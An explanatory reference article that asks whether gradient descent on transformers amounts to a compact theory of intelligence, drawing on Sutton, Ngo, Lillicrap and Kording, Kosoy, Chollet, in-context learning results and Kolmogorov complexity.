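# Is gradient descent on transformers itself a compact theory of intelligence?

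## The training recipe and what the bitter lesson says about theory

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of it. Systems such as ChatGPT write by choosing one piece, adding it to the text and repeating. Engineers write a short specification of a network and of a procedure for adjusting it, but not the rules by which the model arrives at those probabilities. Running the procedure on an enormous body of text produces those rules in the form of billions of numbers that nobody can summarise. Some researchers consider the specification to be the compact theory of intelligence that several sciences have looked for. Others think it explains very little, because everything intelligent about the system is in the numbers.

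The *training recipe* is the architecture, loss function, update rule and settings used to turn data into a trained network. It does not include the data. The *weights* are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) is a complete example in a single file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains a small language model and then generates text with it. He lists seven requirements: a set of documents, a tokenizer that cuts them into pieces, code for computing gradients, a GPT-2-like network, an optimizer, a training loop and a generation loop. Everything else, he writes, "is just efficiency". At the scale of a commercial model, whole teams of engineers work on that efficiency, but they make the procedure faster without changing it.

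### What a transformer does with a sequence

Nearly all current language models use the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In their original version, an encoder processed the source sentence and a decoder produced the translation. GPT-type models keep only the decoder, and this description covers that half, using figures from the smaller of the paper's two models.

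A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model looks up a learned vector of 512 numbers for each token, then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention by itself does not account for word order.

Then comes attention, the step by which information moves between positions. For each position the layer computes three new vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the position's current vector by three learned matrices. The match between one position's query and another position's key determines how much of the second position's value flows into the first. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, and with d_k for the length of a key, the whole operation is

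Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The product QKᵀ holds a score for every pair of positions. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the row's total, so each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives a weighted average of the values.

Suppose a position can draw on three positions, the keys have length 4, and the three scores are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values were 10, 20 and 30, the output would be about 14.2. Without the division, the first position would get 0.87 of the total weight. The effect grows with the length of the keys. If the components of a query and a key of length d_k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so for keys of length 64 a typical score is around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues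 suspected that scores this large make softmax's gradients almost vanish and learning stall, so they added the square root.

Language modelling also requires that no position draw on later positions, because otherwise the model could copy the token it is supposed to predict. The decoder therefore sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weighting of zero.

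Each layer runs eight such operations, or heads, side by side and combines their outputs with a further learned matrix. It then applies a small network to every position separately:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

The feed-forward network expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and compresses the result back to 512. After attention and again after the feed-forward network, the layer adds the step's output to its input and rescales the sum. The 2017 model stacked six such layers. After the last one, a matrix and a softmax convert each position's vector into probabilities for the next token.

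These formulas contain nothing about English, German or grammar, so any information the system has about language must come from the matrices, which hold about 3.1 million weights in the attention and feed-forward steps of a single layer. Vaswani and colleagues inspected the trained heads and found that different heads performed different tasks, though nobody had assigned them. Many of these tasks appeared to be related to sentence structure.

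The transformer was designed mainly for speed. Earlier recurrent networks processed a text one position at a time, so longer texts required more sequential steps, and extra hardware could not reduce their number. Computing attention weights involves no sequential processing, according to the textbook *Machine Learning* (2025), so a chip can handle all positions of a training text at once. On eight graphics processors, the smaller model trained in 12 hours and the larger in three and a half days. The larger model beat every earlier system on the English–German translation test with a fraction of the usual training computation.

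### The loss and the update

Training needs one number that measures how badly the model predicts. For a text of T tokens it is the next-token loss,

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1))

where the sum runs over all the tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If three successive tokens had received probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the loss with logarithms to base 2 would be the average of 1, 2 and 3, or 2 bits per token. A model that spread its probability evenly over 37,000 tokens would score 15.2 bits.

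Gradient descent lowers this number by repeating one line:

w ← w − η∇L

w stands for all the weights. The gradient ∇L lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Every weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss.

A model with one weight shows the whole mechanism. Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and the model gives A the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) whatever came before. The weight w starts at 0, so p = 0.5. If the next token in the text is A, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693 and its gradient is p − 1 = −0.5. With η = 1, the update raises w from 0 to 0.5. The probability of A is now 0.622, and the loss on the same token has fallen to 0.474.

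If the text is long and A fills three of every four positions, the average gradient is p − 0.75. With small steps, the weight settles where this is zero, at w = ln 3, or about 1.10. That number is a fact about the text, stored in a form set by the architecture. It isn't in the recipe, and the same recipe would produce a different weight from a text with a different share of A's. The billions of weights in a language model also record facts about its training text, but nobody can say in words what most of them record.

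Practical training recipes are more detailed than the one-line update rule. Vaswani and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps, estimating the gradient at each step from a batch of roughly 25,000 source and 25,000 target tokens. They used the Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each weight using running averages of past gradients. They raised the learning rate linearly for 4,000 steps, to a peak of about 0.0007, then lowered it in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. They also switched off a random tenth of the numbers passing between parts of a layer. People found these settings by trial and error, and none of them follows from the loss or the update rule.

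After this pretraining, developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and gradient updates make the high-scoring answers more probable. The network and the form of the update stay the same, but the training signal is now the answer's score instead of what a person wrote next.

### Sutton's two claims

Rich Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he reviewed seventy years of AI research and drew two conclusions that readers have often treated as one.

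Sutton's first claim is about methods. He argues that researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge the natural way to improve a program. But the cost of computation has fallen exponentially. Over a period slightly longer than a research project, much more of it becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit. He gives examples from four fields. The program that beat the chess champion Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Twenty years later, search combined with learning by self-play succeeded in Go. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical models beat entries built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision,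 deep networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, fits this history only partly. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who describes himself as an outsider to the field, went back to its published description. The program evaluated about 200 million positions a second, but it scored them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert chess knowledge. One of these, a rule about the value of a rook behind a certain kind of pawn, was critical in one game of the match, according to the program's builders. Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid and guesses, admittedly without evidence, that it would have beaten a pure self-learning program in 1997. Later systems do support Sutton's claim. AlphaZero, for example, taught itself chess, Go and shogi from the rules alone. Nielsen objects that a method that wins "ultimately" may win in five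 years or in a hundred, so the claim gives little guidance about the present.

Sutton's second claim is that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, because these belong to an outside world whose complexity has no end. He thinks researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity.

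The second claim does not follow from the first. Hand-built knowledge could do worse for reasons unrelated to irreducible complexity: experts may have written down the wrong things, or their time may cost more than computation. One of Sutton's own examples also fits the second claim badly. The vision networks he praises use convolution, which applies the same detector at every place in an image and so builds in an assumption of spatial symmetry. This is far less knowledge than a catalogue of object shapes, but it is still built-in knowledge. Nielsen reports that some physicists find certain problems close to hopeless for standard deep learning until they build in the relevant symmetries. The defensible version of the claim would be that a little structure of the right kind helps and a lot of detailed content does not. The interesting question is then how much structure counts as a little.

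Some people, including Sutton, doubt that language models are an instance of the lesson. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel told him that people had used the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton agreed that these models use massive computation, but said they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since people wrote the text they learn from. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models the next example of an approach built on human knowledge losing to a more general one. He also described the lesson as an empirical observation about the past seventy years that need not hold for the next seventy.

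### Momentum, fitness and the case against a clean theory

In 2018, some months before Sutton's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked what sort of concept intelligence is and offered two models. One is momentum, which is mass times velocity and obeys exact equations that physicists can use to prove things about it. The other is evolutionary fitness. Biology makes little sense without it, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thinks this is due to more than ignorance, because fitness depends on the organism's whole body, all its genes and its entire environment, so a full statement of it would be about as long as a description of all three.

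Ngo used the term *realism about rationality* for the view that reasoning and intelligence are like momentum in that a simple and powerful theoretical framework could capture them. He did not count brute-force ideals such as AIXI, a mathematical agent that considers every computable hypothesis, as frameworks of this kind. He was sceptical of realism about rationality, observing that human and animal intelligence is messy and so are neural networks, the closest copy of it that anyone has made.

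Sutton's essay understandably reinforced this scepticism. If the contents of minds are irredeemably complex, intelligence looks like fitness. The success of large networks then looks like evidence against searching for a clean logical core, since the researchers who did so lost to those who trained large, illegible matrices. In online arguments about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that spent years on the mathematics of ideal agents, critics have put its work in the same class as Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense as logical rules. They argue that both assumed the inner workings of intelligence must be mostly legible, and that the bitter lesson is one special case of the problems this assumption causes.

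Cyc should not be grouped with mathematical theories of learning or agency. Cyc was an attempt to write down what a mind contains, while a mathematical theory of this kind is meant to explain how any mind comes to contain things, and Sutton's essay is not directed against that. He recommends meta-methods, and his last sentence complains that building in human discoveries makes it harder to see how "the discovering process" can work, which suggests he thinks the process can be understood. Six years later he told Patel that "simple basic principles are winning the day" and described an agent with four parts: a policy that selects actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that constructs the current state, and a model of what each action would lead to. That is a short theory of intelligence, though it differs from the recipe for language models.

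Ngo's comparison also applies to the process that produces beetles. The fitness of a given beetle may have no short formula, but natural selection can be stated briefly: organisms vary, offspring inherit the variations, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The corresponding question for AI is whether gradient descent on a transformer is a similarly compact theory of the process that produces trained networks, and if so, whether such a theory explains enough to count as a theory of intelligence.

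### Two answers and five conditions

One answer holds that the recipe is the compact theory. Its supporters can agree with Sutton that the contents of a mind have no short description, and add that nobody should have expected one because those contents come from the world. In their view, a theory had to explain how a system acquires the contents, and a page or two of mathematics now does that. Scott Alexander comes close to this position in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), which draws on the same Sutton essay that others cite against theory. He describes animal and human intelligence as a "blob" of neural network whose mildly clever arrangement lets it learn efficiently. He argues that a bigger blob, a cleverer arrangement and more training data give more ability across a wide range of tasks.

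The rival answer is that the intelligence is all in the weights. The update rule works the same way whatever it is minimising, and the same code run on random digits would produce a network that can do nothing. In the one-weight example, everything specific to the text ended up in the number 1.10, which someone with only the recipe would not know. On this view, the recipe is not a theory of intelligence because it leaves out what the weights contain.

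Both sides can accept every fact so far and still disagree, because they expect different things from a theory. Five conditions spell out those expectations. The conditions were written for this reference; neither Sutton nor Ngo proposes them.

*Brevity* is how short the candidate is, measured by description length, the number of bits needed to specify it so that someone else could reproduce it (Kolmogorov complexity is the idealised version). The measure applies to the recipe without the data or the weights. Brevity alone is easy to achieve, since "try every possible program until one works" is shorter than any transformer but useless.

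The second condition, *sufficiency*, therefore asks whether the recipe actually produces intelligence, given data and an obtainable amount of computation. The answer depends heavily on what "intelligence" means. Alexander treats it as a bundle of abilities that tend to rise together, as verbal and math scores on the SAT do, with a correlation of 0.72. Sutton uses John McCarthy's definition, the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, and denies that predicting the next token is a goal, since the prediction changes nothing in the world. A model could be intelligent by Alexander's definition but not by Sutton's. Also, if the training text already contains the results of human thought, the recipe may have copied intelligence that something else produced.

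The question for *specificity* is whether these particular choices matter or whether others would do as well. Vaswani and colleagues replaced their fixed position vectors with learned ones and got nearly identical results, so a theory need not include that choice. The scaling by √d_k does matter, since earlier work had found that dot-product attention without it does worse than a rival form when keys are long. If almost any large network with almost any update rule would serve, a compact theory might still exist, but it would not be a theory of transformers or of gradient descent. Sutton raises a related doubt in the interview with Patel. He says that gradient descent finds a solution to the problems it was trained on, but nothing in it favours solutions that carry over well to new ones. When networks do generalise well, he says, it is because researchers tinkered until they did. If he is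 right, the recipe leaves out part of the theory, which is how researchers choose and adjust the recipe.

The recipe meets the *prediction* condition if someone can use it to say what training will produce before running it. A physicist who knows the momentum of two balls can calculate how they will leave a collision. Vaswani and colleagues had to train their larger model and measure its score of 28.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, because the recipe gave them no way to calculate that figure in advance. A recipe whose results can be found only by experiment is closer to a cooking recipe than to mechanics. Natural selection also makes weak predictions, which suggests that a theory can fall short on this condition and still be worth having.

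The last condition, *generality*, requires the candidate to cover minds other than the ones it was built to make, such as animals, people and programs of quite different design. Alexander thinks brains and language models are the same kind of thing, but Sutton disagrees. He argues that squirrels learn about their world without anyone showing them examples of the correct action, and that a researcher who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, with language as a thin layer on top.

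## Arguments over whether the recipe counts as a theory

Much of the dispute between the two answers is about what to require of a theory and which thing to call intelligent. Answering these questions doesn't require a new experiment, although results since 2019 have weakened some of the arguments.

### Code that people understand and weights that they don't

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue for the recipe from their experience of teaching it. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students in deep learning courses come to understand those lines. After training, researchers have every weight and can compute anything they like about the network's inner workings. Yet neither Lillicrap and Kording nor anyone they know can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Their argument comes to this:

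1. People understand a system in a meaningful way only if they have a compact description of it.
2. The architecture, loss function and learning rule have a compact description.
3. A trained network that matches people on a broad range of tasks has none.
4. So what people can understand about such a network is how training produces it.

Lillicrap and Kording support the third premise by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but they say a player who follows three rules is unbeatable. For Go, they count only reasonable play, which they put at 800 moves with 100 options each, and still get 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games. Advice that rules out half of these leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹. They add that the rules of good Go play have a heavy tail, so a player who has learned any small number of them still lacks much of what there is to know.

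The number of games is weak evidence, though. In Nim, two players take counters from heaps, and the heaps can be as large as anyone likes, so there is no limit to the number of possible games. A one-line calculation on the heap sizes still finds a winning move whenever one exists. Better evidence comes from people's failure to find such a rule for Go, despite a long history of instructional books. Researchers have also tried to shrink trained image networks, and Lillicrap and Kording report that they could not readily get below about 100,000 free parameters on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. Even the shrunken networks were unreadable. "Compact" must also mean compact and usable, since a few lines of code that tried every continuation to the end would play perfect Go if any computer could finish running them. (The weights of AlphaZero are themselves the output of a short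 program, which matters for information theory.)

Lillicrap and Kording also explain why a capable network should be hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a famous song has red ones. Nobody is born knowing these facts, and they don't follow from any general principle. The world is full of such facts, and most of the information in a working model of the world comes from the world itself.

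They also say that the recipe is more useful than the weights. Someone who has a trained image network but doesn't know how it was trained can use it for little beyond its original task, while someone with the recipe can change the loss, the architecture or the data to build a network for a different task. This was a fair description of image networks in 2019, but it describes language models less well, because people who know nothing about gradient descent give them new tasks by typing instructions.

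Ierusalem and Senin replied three months later in *What Does It Mean to Understand?* (2019), a list of numbered propositions, many of which they assert without argument. Their main point is that understanding a network's code is not the same as understanding the network. They imagine a model with 1,000 weights and 10,000 lines of code. They say people would understand the code better even though it is longer, so compactness can't be what makes code intelligible. They think the difference is that programmers can trace a mistake in code to its effects, while nobody can always do this for a mistake in a network's architecture. They would accept that someone understands neural networks if that person, on hearing that the best model for a task has 100 layers, could answer that it has 101.

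Few sciences would pass the 101-layer test. Aerodynamics is a theory of flight, yet designers still test wings in wind tunnels. But the reply does identify a gap in the original argument. Lillicrap and Kording show that people know what the recipe tells a computer to do, and that changing the recipe is a good way to get different networks. Their argument supports the recipe's brevity and partly supports its sufficiency, but it barely addresses prediction.

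### Why AIXI does not count

Ngo's description of realism about rationality leaves out AIXI, and his reason might also exclude gradient descent. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. At each moment the agent considers every program that could be producing its observations and discards those that contradict what it has seen so far. It gives each remaining program a weight that depends on the program's length ℓ in bits:

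weight = 2^(−ℓ)

A 10-bit program therefore gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program, which is a precise form of Occam's razor. The agent then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, using these weights to average over the remaining programs. No computer can do this, because some programs run forever without producing anything and no general procedure can identify them all.

Ngo said he excluded brute-force approaches such as AIXI for the same reason that he doesn't regard physics as a simple yet powerful description of biology. The laws of physics are short and govern every cell, but nobody learns from them why birds have wings. Ngo seems to be assuming that a theory of a subject has to capture the regularities specific to it. AIXI doesn't meet this requirement because it deals with intelligence only by dealing with every possible computation.

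Part of this objection doesn't apply to gradient descent, which runs on ordinary hardware and does not search by brute force. If each of the 3.1 million weights in one layer of the 2017 transformer could take just ten values, a brute-force search would have 10^3,100,000 settings to try. A single gradient calculation gives a useful direction for all the weights at once. Engineers also run the recipe forward from random weights to a working language model, whereas in practice nobody can run the laws of physics forward from a lifeless pond to a frog.

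The other part of the objection still applies. The formulas for attention and for the update contain no concept of a plan, an inference or an object, and someone who knew only those formulas could not explain how a model translates a sentence. In this respect the recipe resembles physics more than biology. Running it gives researchers as many trained networks as their computing budgets allow, but a theory is supposed to explain those networks.

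AIXI also includes a definition of success, which the recipe lacks. Its behaviour is the best possible on average across the environments it considers, so a researcher can at least ask how close another agent comes to it. The training loss is not a comparable standard, since nobody defines intelligence as a low loss on a particular body of text.

### Natural selection as a precedent

If failing to imply the details of its products disqualified a short mechanism, natural selection would not be a theory either. Suppose that a variant leaves 1.1 offspring for every one that the alternative leaves. If it makes up a share p of the population now, its share in the next generation is

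p′ = 1.1p / (1.1p + 1 − p)

The ratio of the variant to its rival is multiplied by 1.1 each generation, so the variant takes about 96 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%. The calculation is exact, but biologists have to measure the 1.1, which depends on wing shape, parasites, weather and everything else that affects the animal. The mechanism of selection doesn't determine that number, let alone what the animal is like.

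Natural selection does imply some facts about animals in general. If females outnumber males in a population, the average son will have more offspring than the average daughter, so parents who tend to produce sons will have more grandchildren. The advantage disappears as the numbers even out. This explains why many species have roughly equal numbers of males and females, and a biologist can derive it without knowing what the species looks like.

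The recipe has similar implications. In the one-weight model, training settled where the predicted share of A's matched their actual share in the text. For any text and any network, a next-token loss rewards a model for giving each token its actual probability in that context. But no comparable principle predicts which attention heads will form or which abilities a model will gain.

Natural selection applies to bacteria and beetles alike, while a transformer recipe that specifies 4,000 steps of rising learning rate is closer to one breeder's instructions for one greenhouse. The counterpart of natural selection would be a broader statement, perhaps that repeated small changes that lower prediction error will build useful structure in almost any large adjustable system. If that statement is true, it is a better candidate for a theory than the recipe, and the transformer is one instance of it.

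The parallel also bears on an objection based on the variety of minds. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who see intelligence as one universal capacity, from pluralists, who see many capacities, each tied to its own environment. A desert ant finds its way home by tracking the distances and directions it has travelled, but this method would do badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Realists see the two methods as solutions to the single problem of planning a path, while pluralists deny that the ant and an animal in the forest share a problem. The two groups also interpret scaling results differently. Realists see progress towards general intelligence, and pluralists see improvement on particular benchmarks.

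If the pluralists are right, no formula covers both kinds of navigation. But natural selection produced both, and one learning procedure could also produce capacities that have little in common. A pluralist can therefore accept a compact account of how capacities arise and still deny that it describes a single thing called intelligence.

### Why a theorist would want more than the recipe

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), is trying to build a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives her reasons. Without a theory, it is hard to be confident that experimental results will carry over to new domains, scales, architectures and algorithms. A theory would also let researchers prove that a design is safe within a model, leaving only the model's assumptions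 to check. And it would improve their informal reasoning, much as concepts such as heat, work and entropy help engineers think about engines.

Kosoy starts from AIXI and lists its flaws. One of her main demands is that a theory guarantee that the agent learns, and specify how long this takes. Whichever hypothesis about the environment is true, the agent should come to behave as well as if it had known this from the start. AIXI does well on average across possible worlds, but this doesn't ensure that it does well in the actual one.

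Her password example shows why such guarantees are hard to get. An agent types bits into a terminal and receives a reward only when it enters the whole password correctly. A 20-bit password has about a million possibilities, so the agent needs about half a million attempts on average. Each further bit lengthens the description of the environment by one bit and doubles the search. An environment can therefore be very simple to describe but very slow to learn, even for an agent that prefers simple explanations. Irreversible choices also make guarantees hard to get. If one of two doors leads to permanent ruin and nothing indicates which, no agent can find out without risking ruin.

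A theory of this kind specifies which environments an agent can learn, how quickly, and under what assumptions. A theorist can ask these questions about the recipe, but the recipe doesn't contain the answers, so for someone with Kosoy's aims it is something that needs a theory. Similarly, a cipher's specification can be short and contain no explanation of why the cipher is hard to break, even if the cipher runs on every phone and has survived every attack so far.

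When Kosoy and Ngo argued about his essay in 2018, she used cryptography as an example. She said someone in the 1960s could have dismissed the field as too messy for theory to help. Cryptographers have since reduced the security of many protocols to a few well-studied conjectures, though they still can't prove them. She also asked whether Ngo's scepticism extended to computational learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and computation a learner needs.

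Ngo accepted that computational learning theory was evidence for realism about rationality. But as far as he knew, it had not played an important role in the success of deep learning. He suggested that it might be like mathematical models of evolution, which are true but don't help anyone build better birds. Kosoy answered that the theory had played a minor role, for example in deep Q-learning, which adapts an older reinforcement learning algorithm that has guarantees. She added that models of evolution might help people build better evolutionary processes, and that a model of birds would inevitably be messier.

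Ngo had the better of the history, since Vaswani and colleagues found the settings of their recipe by trial and error. Kosoy's remark about evolutions fits deep learning better than his about birds, however. What engineers design is the training process, so a theory of that process would be a theory of the thing they design. (Some such theory is now emerging, and its predictions are the best test of it.)

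Her reasons for expecting a simple theory are weaker than her reasons for wanting one. She argued that rationality should have a simple theory because people need it to discover physics, which makes it in a sense more fundamental than physics. Ngo pointed out that people use mathematics to analyse tic-tac-toe, even though mathematics is much more complex than the game. Rationality, likewise, need not be simple just because people use it to find simple laws.

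### Whether the learner or the result is intelligent

A theory of training is a theory of intelligence only if intelligence has something to do with training. The usual argument that it does comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire skills. Developers can produce as much skill as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data, so a high score at chess is weak evidence of a program's intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, taking into account the range of tasks, how far they go beyond its preparation, what it knew at the start and how much experience it used. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new game, one after 100 rounds and the other after 10 million, they are equally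 skilled at the game, but the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

His distinction seems to favour the recipe. If intelligence is the process of acquiring skill, and a language model acquires skill through training, then the training recipe is the place to look for intelligence, and the weights only store the result. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) supports this shift in focus from the results of training to its efficiency, and expresses the hope that it will direct attention to the internal architecture behind that efficiency.

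The recipe scores poorly under the same definition, because a system rates lower the more experience it needs to acquire a skill, and language models train on trillions of tokens. Chollet also says that people who call a chess program intelligent confuse a process, the thinking of the researchers who wrote the program, with its product. Researchers wrote the training recipe too, so by that reasoning it is a product of human intelligence, although one that goes on to acquire skills of its own.

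Others doubt the definition of intelligence as efficient skill acquisition. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls such skill acquisition a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that so broad a notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. He tests systems on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

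### Learning within a prompt

Language models complicate Chollet's division because a trained model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. They often study it on a small problem where the prompt contains pairs of numbers (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on that follow a hidden rule y = wx, then a new x, and the model must predict y.

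One way to solve the problem is to start from w = 0 and take a step of gradient descent on the squared errors, ½Σ(wxᵢ − yᵢ)². This changes w to ηΣxᵢyᵢ, so the prediction for the new x is ηΣ(x·xᵢ)yᵢ. An attention layer without its softmax computes Σ(q·kᵢ)vᵢ. If the query is x, the keys are the xᵢ and the values are ηyᵢ, then the two sums are identical and the layer has carried out the step. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new x of 3 and η = 0.1, the layer predicts 3, while the right answer is 6. A second step on the remaining errors gives 4.5, and each further step halves the remaining error.

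This construction shows what attention could do. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes a further finding that ordinary training can produce the same weights. The learned procedure can also improve on plain gradient descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that if training inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, a model can learn to rescale those directions and so reach the answer faster on typical prompts. The procedure in the weights therefore reflects the data as well as the recipe. These results come from simplified models on regression problems. A rival account describes in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference.

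Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove something more general about how a fixed network can behave as if its weights had changed. Let a be the vector that attention passes on for a query without the prompt, and a + δ the vector it passes on with the prompt. The next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W. Removing the prompt and adding the following matrix to W gives exactly the same result:

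ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This is because (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). With single numbers, if W = 2, a = 1 and δ = 0.5, the prompt raises the output from 2 to 3, and changing W to 3 would do the same.

Dherin and colleagues caution that the model never computes the weight change ΔW, and that the equation holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network. They also rewrite the sequence of changes as gradient descent, but note that any sequence of additions to the weights can be written that way. Whether the changes are useful depends on what the network learned in training.

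Chollet's distinction between skill and the ability to acquire it still holds with in-context learning, but a trained model now has both. The recipe acquires skills slowly over a training run, and it produces a model that can itself acquire skills quickly from a prompt. By Chollet's definition, some of the intelligence is then in the weights, and a theory of the recipe would have to explain why training on text produces such a learner at all.

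In a 2024 interview with Patel, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, Chollet denied that prompts let language models learn in the sense he cares about. He described the models as memories that fetch stored solution programs and cannot put together new ones. Patel objected that Google's Gemini 1.5 had learned to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers from a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a template from its vast training data, and said that language models would do well on ARC if Patel were right.

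OpenAI's o3 reached a high score on the original version of ARC in December 2024, and later models have done so too. Chollet had already said that a developer could reach a high score by training on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, and a score alone can't rule that out. But he had also cited poor results on ARC as evidence that the models could not adapt to new tasks, and he no longer has that evidence.

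### Architecture or accumulated knowledge

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had an earlier version of the argument about where ability comes from. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) records their disagreement over whether one AI system could improve so quickly that it outran the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered a great deal, and pointed to how much humans gained from having a better brain design than chimpanzees. Hanson thought most ability comes from accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts. In Yudkowsky's recollection, Hanson treated the human advantage as a one-time gain from becoming able to accumulate culture.

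In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted it as evidence for his side of that debate. The program used no human games or hand-made features, and it had one network where the previous version had two. It passed human level within three days and became the strongest version yet. Yudkowsky observed that it played better without centuries of human opening sequences and tactics.

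Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple general tools with superhuman results, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He did not expect a few such tools to be enough for a system with abilities as broad as the world economy's, because programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, whose details matter more than their architecture. He thought the best evidence was the complexity of strong, broad systems, of which the human brain was arguably the only available example.

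Hanson's expectation of complicated combinations has done badly since language models arrived, because a single short architecture now translates, writes programs and answers questions about chemistry. Yudkowsky later wrote that events had gone further in his direction than he had argued for, and that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity it took to make systems that generalise. Hanson looks better on the source of the knowledge, because language models learn from as much accumulated human knowledge as their developers can collect, whereas AlphaGo Zero discarded it.

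Sutton's 2025 objection starts from that dependence. He told Patel that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. People have models of the world, but a system that imitates them need not have one. The model also gets no feedback in normal use about what it should have said. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) describes a talk in which he showed a video of an infant crawling and examining toys to illustrate how humans generate new knowledge through experience. If he is right, the recipe explains how machines get intelligence from people, but not how intelligence arises in the first place.

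The objection applies more to a next-token loss on human writing than to gradient descent, which doesn't depend on human data. AlphaGo Zero proved this by using gradient descent to train a network without human examples. But it had exact rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as it needed, advantages that are rare outside games. It also combined its network with a search through possible moves. Patel pointed to models that had learned to solve olympiad mathematics problems through reinforcement learning. Sutton accepted that these models have a goal in some sense, but replied that mathematics is mostly computation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience.

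Patel also questioned whether people are so different. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, from making the bait and finding the seal to preparing the meat safely. In Henrich's account, each generation has to copy its elders before it can make small changes. Sutton agreed, but he called culture, like language, a small thing on top of the learning that humans share with other animals. For Patel, what needs explaining is the ability to go to the moon, which no other animal has.

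## What information theory says about recipes and weights

Sutton calls the contents of minds irredeemably complex, and Lillicrap and Kording say that a capable trained network has no compact description. Testing either claim requires a definition of a description and a way to measure its length. Algorithmic information theory provides both, and it shows that each claim holds only with qualifications.

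### The shortest program that prints a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that lists them in full. There are too few short programs for most strings to have one. At most one string in 2^c has a program c bits shorter than itself, which for c = 20 is about one string in a million.

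K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. If x is a novel in capital letters and y is the same novel in ordinary type, K(x) may be millions of bits, while K(x|y) is the length of a small routine that capitalizes letters.

Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, because a program in one language can run in another if you add an interpreter, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x. Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that no such limit applies to a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter built on the same mathematics, so changing the language can change an agent's score by any amount.

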